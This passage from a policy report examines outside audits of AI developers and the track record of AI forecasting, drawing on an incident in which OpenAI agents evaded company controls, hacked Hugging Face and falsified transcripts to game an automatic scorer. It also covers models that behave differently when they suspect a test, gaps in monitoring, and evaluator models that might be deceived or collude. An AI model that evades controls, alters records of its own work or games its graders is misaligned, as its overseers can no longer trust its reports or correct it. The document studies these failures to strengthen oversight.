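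Another part of the definition comes closer to covering what happened. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents got around its controls, and some tampered with the records of their own actions. OpenAI could argue that all this happened during a test, and the state could reply that the test was designed to provoke hacking of practice targets, not deception of OpenAI. They would then have to argue whether the risk of catastrophe had materially risen. New York's reporting duty starts only in January 2027.

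Even a law that clearly applied would have changed little. If OpenAI had treated the server compromise of 5 July as a reportable incident, the 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

At first, the public got more detail from Hugging Face, the victim, than from OpenAI. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier announcement (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI promised more after an internal review, and eventually published a long and fairly self-critical technical report, in which it concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

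### What outside investigators added

OpenAI also invited two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

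The investigators and the company disagree about the aim of the attack. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal the solutions to the exercises. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to understand the automatic scorer. Many had accidentally been given impossible exercises, and they were looking for a general way to make a failed attempt look like a pass. The aim affects the remedy, because keeping the answers off the internet can stop agents from stealing them but not from trying to fool whoever marks their work.

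The three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, over three visits. OpenAI had planned one visit but invited them back after they raised questions about how it had assembled the data and pointed out that the data was incomplete. The extra days allowed them to correct at least one mistake. Until the third visit, they had thought a name that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a project, when it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

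OpenAI also set the scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the May incidents, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. The investigators therefore did not examine why staff let the exercises continue after the June alert, which a regulator would probably ask first. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published, and checking its claims was not part of their task. OpenAI's own account is still the only public source on the warnings and the response.

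METR has since set out what a proper investigation would require. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run every model involved, have complete transcripts or environments in which to reconstruct events, interview staff, and search the training data to see how often similar behaviour had occurred before.

### Anthropic's report and METR's audit

The closest comparison between a self-report and an audit concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The company's second Risk Report, a 186-page document published on 14 August 2026, said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

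METR also read a private version, which was less definite than the public one. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and judged it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

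The public statement gave Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false, but it left out how close the guess was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. A penalty for lying does not cover an omission like this, and outsiders know about it only because METR saw both versions.

METR then made its own assessment. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff numbers, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. They neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

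Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. These are the estimates that Bot Mutiny reports:

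| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the same models | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Main analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it understates the real uncertainty. The lower figure in the last row could mean that the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than other companies do.

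METR's "about twice" and Anthropic's "not yet twice" measure different things. Anthropic compared its research speed with what it would have been without AI. METR compared the current pace of growth in model capabilities with the earlier pace, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI alone would have taken it to 1.8, still below 2. Counting whatever help AI already gave before October 2025 would raise that figure. The audit and the self-report roughly agree on the number and differ more in how much doubt they conveyed to the public.

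The doubt matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

One METR researcher, working from public information, came fairly close to learning as much as insiders had. Anthropic had said publicly that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and Kwa (2026) calculated in July that coding agents had probably more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Effective output is a different quantity again, because researchers also wait for computing power, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the conclusion. Inside data made more difference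 to estimates of how fast the models themselves were improving. The scores of unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who saw only the public models could make that argument.

Asking employees directly would have worked badly. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days can still wait just as long for the result.

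### Evaluators inside the company

The METR team at Anthropic were close to being embedded evaluators but did not have an employee's full access. Anthropic has pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI presents these agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the US government.

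Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. An employee can look around, whereas OpenAI gives each assessor access only to resources selected for the agreed assessment. METR, for example, will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. METR may set its own priorities within that run, but the agreement does not cover other runs.

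The terms of three projects show how much the arrangements vary:

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much faster is AI research becoming? | How did the agents behave in the Hugging Face attack? | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would it notice? |
| People and time | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | 3 people for 6 days on site | 6 people for 4 months |
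| Main evidence | Internal data and interviews | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| What the company may remove | Any non-public information | Any non-public information except the broad scope and terms | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the assessor may still say | Whether important findings rest on removed material | Whether important material is missing | How removals affect the conclusions |

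Apollo has also agreed not to publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test. If no document shows this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers might take the refusal as a bad sign, as Grossman's theory of disclosure would suggest, but they would not know what the engineer had said.

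Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has a different role. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The main argument for embedding evaluators is that testing a finished model happens too late and reveals too little. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that no customer would have used, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have covered it. Its habits had also developed over time. Some of the agents that set up the message board in July came from a model trained during the weeks when other agents were already using an earlier board. An evaluator with the training records could have found this overlap, while one who received only the final model would have had to guess.

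Embedded evaluators can also learn how a company uses its models. During its time at Anthropic, METR learned when each internal model became available to most employees. Officials can use that date to tell when a model began to affect the company's work, even if the model hasn't been released to the public.

### Capture, redaction and unusable evidence

An evaluator who depends on a company for access may go easy on it, as Gujarat's auditors did with the factories that hired them. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it does need them to invite it back. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations, though companies let it use their models for free. During the Hugging Face investigation, that free use came to about $400,000 of credit.

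Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and they say this influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. Few auditors in any industry admit this. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell from the published text which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. Developers could also capture auditors in a more ordinary way, by buying them. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

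METR has repeatedly and publicly contradicted the companies that host it, including on whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. This is the best reply to the charge of capture, because it makes it unlikely that METR simply writes what companies want. But the next evaluator may not be as willing to disagree with them. If a government chose the evaluators and gave them a legal right of entry, a company could not punish a harsh report by refusing to invite them back.

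Companies can also invite audits for reasons that have little to do with candour. METR's report appeared two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. A finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before might please investors even if it worried regulators.

The more serious problem with the November report is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to METR's conclusions. METR could publish its broad conclusions and a table showing which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa quotes METR as writing that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds as the company.

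Developers do not always use this power so heavily. OpenAI limited the Hugging Face report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from over a hundred in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. The investigators said they had disclosed any other important removals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, carries a similar statement. Those two reports were about models misbehaving, whereas the November report was about how to build better models faster. Competitors would like to know that, and it is also what a government most needs to know if it worries about AI improving itself.

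A government could avoid the commercial objection by reading the full report in confidence. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

A third complaint is that access can produce more material than investigators can use. The investigators at OpenAI had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and gave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some relevant activity was missing from the data. More time would help, and Apollo will have roughly a hundred person-weeks, compared with fewer than four for the Hugging Face investigation. But Apollo's task will be harder, because it must look for misbehaviour that may not exist, while the Hugging Face investigators knew that an attack had taken place.

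### How much an audit can establish

When a company announces only that it has passed an outside audit, readers learn little about how thorough the audit was. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, and co-authors proposed a scale for this, called AI Assurance Levels. The levels run from 1 to 4, and each step up requires more access and less trust in the company.

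Level 1 resembles the outside testing that developers already arranged at the time. An auditor examines one system for a limited period with limited access, and can conclude that the system did well or badly in certain tests and that the company's claims match what it showed the auditor. At Level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and examines the organisation as well as its models. The auditor can then judge whether the company follows its safety practices. Brundage and co-authors recommend Level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

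The upper levels move towards continuous checks that a dishonest company could not easily defeat. A Level 4 auditor could rule out significant deception with enough confidence for governments to base an international agreement on the result. At the lower levels, a finding of no unreported models can only mean that the company did not show the auditor any.

By this scale, METR's access at Anthropic went beyond Level 1. But Anthropic supplied the records and could refuse requests, and METR could not independently verify that the records were complete. Nothing suggests that Anthropic hid anything from METR, but an audit at this level probably would not have detected it.

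### Models that recognise tests

A model's awareness that it is being evaluated can mislead even a well-equipped auditor at a fully honest company. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases.

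An audit could reveal much less if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 trials and sees no misbehaviour. If all the trials count, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. Now suppose that the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and that it does so in 96% of trials. Only the other 40 trials are informative, and the auditor can be 95% confident only that the rate when the model does not suspect a test is below about 7%. This is the worst case. A model that considers the possibility of a test may well behave no differently, and the auditor cannot tell from the 96% figure alone whether it does.

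A model's behaviour can change with the setting even if the model has not detected a test. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding computer systems during the hacking exercises. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. That is good news for ChatGPT's users, but an auditor who tested only the public configuration could have measured less than a hundredth of the rate inside the company.

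The agents in the attack wrongly believed that the scorer would inspect the transcripts of their work to see how they had reached their answers, and they looked for ways to alter those transcripts. Of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, roughly 7% contained small-scale falsifications by the agents. Because agents can alter the records of their own work, auditors increasingly need a second record that the agents cannot reach.

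Embedded evaluators can partly get around models' suspicion that they are being tested by examining what models did in ordinary work, when nobody had set a test. One of the four claims that Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. A model that always suspected a test might always behave well, which would be welcome for as long as the suspicion lasted. However, records of ordinary work contain few of the rare, high-stakes situations that a test can create on demand.

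### What auditors have corrected and what they missed

So far, audits have been most useful for exposing weak arguments. METR reviewed Anthropic's case about the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025, in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and has since reviewed several more reports. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) expected the company to publish a revised version after the review.

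The review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report was more critical. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The survey's size mattered more than the miscount. If 20 people had answered and all had said "no", the true share of staff who would say "yes" could still be as high as 14%, compared with 15% if 19 had answered.

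METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A regulator who read only the February report would therefore have accepted a true conclusion for bad reasons, and might have accepted a false one the next time.

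Auditors have also found gaps in companies' precautions. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when outside testing began, although agents had started misusing internal systems during training in May. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

Developers sometimes find problems that outside auditors do not. Anthropic disclosed in August that a gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests, had lasted eleven months before the company noticed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company had to revise its earlier view of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. METR's reviews in that period dealt with sabotage and automated research, so they did not cover this risk. Mowshowitz,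 in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing a good deal that it did not have to, provided that it was "not silently omitting the worst of it". None of the audits was designed to check for such omissions.

No auditor has shown that a frontier model is safe. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low because of what those models could not yet do, so that reassurance lasts only until newer models can do those things. If Anthropic's models really are improving at twice their old pace, six months between reports now allows as much progress as a year did before.

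## The track record of AI forecasts and their use to governments

Officials who rely on METR's reassurance about Anthropic's July models need a forecast of roughly when newer models will make it out of date, because they can't learn this from an audit of existing models.

### Who forecasts AI, and how

The simplest forecasting method is to measure an ability repeatedly and extend the trend. METR does this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

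Surveys collect the opinions of many specialists. Tournaments also score participants, and usually include superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests about world events. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. The price means little if hardly anyone trades, which is common with obscure questions.

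AI models can also make forecasts, and they are cheap enough to run that the forecasts can be updated every day. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, reports that professional forecasters outscored bots in four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though their lead in one contest could have been due to chance. The review casts doubt on papers in which models match superforecasters, because the researchers tested the models on past questions and the answers may have leaked to the models.

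The British government runs its own tests to measure AI trends. Its AI Security Institute has tested over 30 advanced models since November 2023, and at first shared the results mainly with officials and AI companies, according to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that some abilities were doubling every eight months. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that this was "not a prediction about the future". But officials have little use for a past trend unless they expect some of it to continue. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre does make projections, and covers AI-enabled threats to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*.

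In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*). The think tank RAND, which does much of its work for the US government, runs a public forecasting platform, though no agency has to act on its forecasts. In early December 2025, the crowd on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page put the chance of a federal law regulating AI by the end of the year at 1%.

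### Scoring a forecast

The two usual scores for forecasts compare a stated probability with what happened. The squared error, or Brier score, is (outcome − forecast)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and the best possible score is zero.

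| Forecast | Squared error if it happens | Squared error if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 | −3.91 | −0.02 |
| 9% | 0.828 | 0.0081 | −2.41 | −0.09 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.1% has a squared error of 0.998, only slightly worse than that of the 2% forecast, but a log score of −6.91.

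Both rules reward honesty. Someone who believes the probability is *p* but says *q* can expect a squared error of

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A government that will learn the outcome soon enough can therefore pay for accuracy directly, and has no need of the Bayesian Truth Serum.

A government usually won't learn the outcome of a catastrophe forecast soon enough to judge the forecast by it. If a developer reports a risk of 0.1% a year when it believes the risk is 5%, each year without a catastrophe favours the lower figure by a factor of only 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05. About 60 such years would have to pass before the record favoured 0.1% over 5% by 20 to 1, and by then nobody would be training the same kind of model.

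### The 2022 tournament

The largest test of how well people forecast such risks ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute had 169 experts and superforecasters answer 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks their forecasts on the 38 questions whose outcomes are now known.

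AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks (standard tests of ability), superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The four mistakes were probably related, since a single error about the general pace of AI could have caused them all.

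The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the rule either. The rule did well partly because some questions were about rare events that did not happen. Even so, a government should probably start with the trend line and ask experts mainly where the trend might not continue.

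Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risk to humanity by 2100, so a government worried about catastrophe cannot simply adopt the estimate of whoever has been most accurate so far.

### Forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Later forecasters could take ChatGPT into account. In a survey about the end of 2025, 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, gave these median forecasts, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares with the results:

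| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
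| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Half of the forecasters expected machines that could do every job by 2030, yet they still underestimated revenue by almost half. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", and OpenAI did so.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. Late in 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score expected by the end of 2030 within weeks of the survey closing, as the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges.

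AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. There are seven of these problems, each with a $1 million prize. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI solving a problem of that kind was about 2054. Todd also reports that AI solved one of the seven in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that.

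Other forecasts have overestimated progress. The best-known is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Its creators graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour time horizon possible by August 2025, but concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress was only somewhat faster than usual. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters in an older contest underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power. Todd finds that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

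Governments also need to read the question that forecasters were asked. The panel once reported that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had predicted that 23% of panellists would say the rapid scenario best matched events. A note in *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected the wording after critics objected. A minister who saw only the first version could have mistaken a prediction about other people's opinions for the probability of rapid progress.

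### Time horizons as a forecasting tool

In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) at METR put the best time horizon at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend to November 2026 gives about six hours. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

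Someone who had assumed a four-month doubling time would have predicted 26.7 hours. Signs that progress had sped up were already visible in early 2025, but nobody could be sure that the faster trend would last, and Todd often assumed something between the slower and faster trends. Extrapolation worked well for those who chose the right past period. The close match is partly luck, because METR has since added harder tasks.

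METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. For its January update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

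However, some doublings of AI time horizons are harder than others. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

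It is also unclear what a given time horizon means outside the test. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls this a huge weakness, since nobody knows what horizon, if any, would let AI replace a company's programmers. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

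*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because real research is messier than a test. The companies' figures would matter more to a government that wanted to know whether models could run a laboratory, but governments can see them only when the companies choose to publish them.

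### Would private data have helped?

Inside information would have done little to improve the failed forecasts of 2022, because the systems that reached gold-medal standard in 2025 did not exist yet. Nobody at the companies could have known how good they would be.

Knowing what developers knew would have helped much more with forecasts a few months ahead. When the Forecasting Research Institute's panel opened a survey on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* recounts that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had been using that model since February, so most of the progress the experts were forecasting had already happened.

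Better data would also have improved the revenue forecast, but only partly. The 2025 survey gave forecasters a partly outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Their median forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would reach 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from the correct figure would give $21.8 billion, which removes about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which the companies may not have foreseen either.

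Outsiders must also guess what developers will disclose. Some forecasters who underestimated Cybench scores thought companies would avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous. The survey's questions about risk levels depended on OpenAI's own ratings, and one question became impossible to answer when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks. Even after 2025 ended, Lifland and Kokotajlo could only guess whether any company had done a larger training run than GPT-4.5's. If developers had to report their computing power, forecasters would at least know the trend so far.

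Public hints from AI developers are a poor substitute for the information behind them. In LEAP's *Wave 2* survey (2025), some forecasters relied on a suggestion from Google DeepMind that it was close to a major mathematical result, while others dismissed such statements as company talk. Outsiders had no way to tell which reaction was right.

The clearest case of forecasters being surprised is METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by then was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. These forecasters all now expect AI to replace companies' human researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, was also surprised by how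 much AI was already accelerating research.

Some outside forecasters changed their minds because of conclusions whose main evidence Anthropic had redacted. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were well above or below its estimate. If the estimate turns out to be too high, inside access will have made some outside forecasts worse.

### Regulation that depends on a forecast

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes giving forecasters inside access to AI developers and making their forecasts legally binding. Many safety policies take effect once a model has shown a dangerous ability, which may be too late. Abaluck's rules would instead take effect based on the predicted chance of harm. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI models, called evaluators, with read-only access to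 every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. The evaluators would run on secure computers with no outside connection and output only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator.

Each forecast is conditional, meaning that it gives the probability of one event if another happens. Abaluck's example specifies every part:

- **Condition:** OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 to software developers before 1 June 2028 without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse.
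- **Event:** an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people anywhere in the world by 1 June 2029.
- **Cause:** access to GPT-7 is essential to the incident or contributes substantially to it.

If the probability is too high, development pauses and people carry out a thorough audit. Work resumes when the forecast risk of resuming has stayed low for a fixed period.

Abaluck leaves the threshold open, so suppose the government sets it at a 0.5% chance of a million deaths. OpenAI must then pause when the median forecast from five evaluators exceeds 0.5%, and may resume when the median for a release with safeguards has stayed below 0.5% for 30 days. If the government values each life at $10 million, a million deaths cost $10 trillion, and a 0.5% chance of them has an expected cost of $50 billion. The threshold makes sense if a pause would remove the whole risk and cost society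 about $50 billion. If the pause would remove only half the risk for the same cost, the threshold should be 1%.

| Evaluator | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| B | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| C | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| D | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| E | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Median | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 1.06% | 0.58% |

OpenAI has to pause, adds the safeguards, and can release GPT-7 a month later. If the rule used the mean, evaluator E alone would keep the pause in place. Whether OpenAI can release the model therefore depends on which of two ordinary averages the rule uses, and neither is obviously correct.

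Human forecasters disagree at least as much, and discussion does not always resolve their disagreements. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 11 people sceptical of the danger from AI debated 11 who were worried. They came closer to agreement on the chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years, where the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's 40%, but that question is too broad to help much with a release date in June.

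OpenAI could also manipulate the median by misleading just one of the five evaluators. If evaluator C lowered its estimate from 0.8% to 0.4%, the median would fall to 0.4% and there would be no pause. Staff who know that evaluators read their research notes could write more reassuring ones, or leave out worrying results. Abaluck would punish deliberate concealment with large fines, suspended licences and criminal charges, but the proposal still relies on audits to check that the evaluators see everything.

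AI models might also deceive the evaluators on their own initiative, or collude with them. Abaluck suggests using evaluators from different sources, keeping them secret from the developers, and raising an alarm at any sign of communication. This would help, but few organisations can build models good enough to act as evaluators, and most of them are the companies being assessed.

A deeper problem is that there is little evidence of how accurate these forecasts are. Suppose an evaluator forecasts the harm GPT-7 would cause if OpenAI released it without safeguards. If the forecast triggers a pause, that release never happens, so nobody can score the forecast. An evaluator that always exaggerated the danger would stop one release after another without accumulating a record of mistakes.

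Abaluck proposes testing evaluators on related events that happen more often, such as release dates, small security failures and the scores of unreleased models. These tests would expose an incompetent evaluator. Passing them is weaker evidence that an evaluator can judge the chance of a million deaths, because short-term accuracy had little to do with views on long-term risk in the 2022 tournament. Abaluck accepts that the best human forecasters still beat models when both have similar information, and wants those forecasters involved until models catch up.

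A more modest version, in which a forecast above 0.5% triggered an audit instead of a pause, would avoid much of this trouble. A false alarm would take a few weeks of auditors' time, and the auditors would learn whether the evaluators had noticed something real.

### When to look, and at whom

Forecasts are good enough to plan audits around. Suppose a government wants to inspect developers before public models can handle tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a working month. Public models can now handle tasks of about 27 hours. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 160 hours in late August 2027. If growth fell back to a doubling every seven months, it would reach 160 hours in May 2028. An error of 2.3 times in the current figure would move the earlier date by a little over four months. Since that date is uncertain and internal models may reach 160 hours sooner, a sensible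 agency would hire its inspectors for spring 2027 and accept that some may start before they are needed.

A forecast is much less useful for deciding whether a particular company has obeyed the law. Suppose forecasters put the chance that at least one of five developers is hiding a failed safety test at 20%. If all five are equally and independently likely to be hiding one, the chance for each is a little over 4%. That may justify checking all five, but not fining any of them. Only someone who examines the test records can find out which developer, if any, is hiding a failed test.

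## What audits and inspections cost, and what they buy

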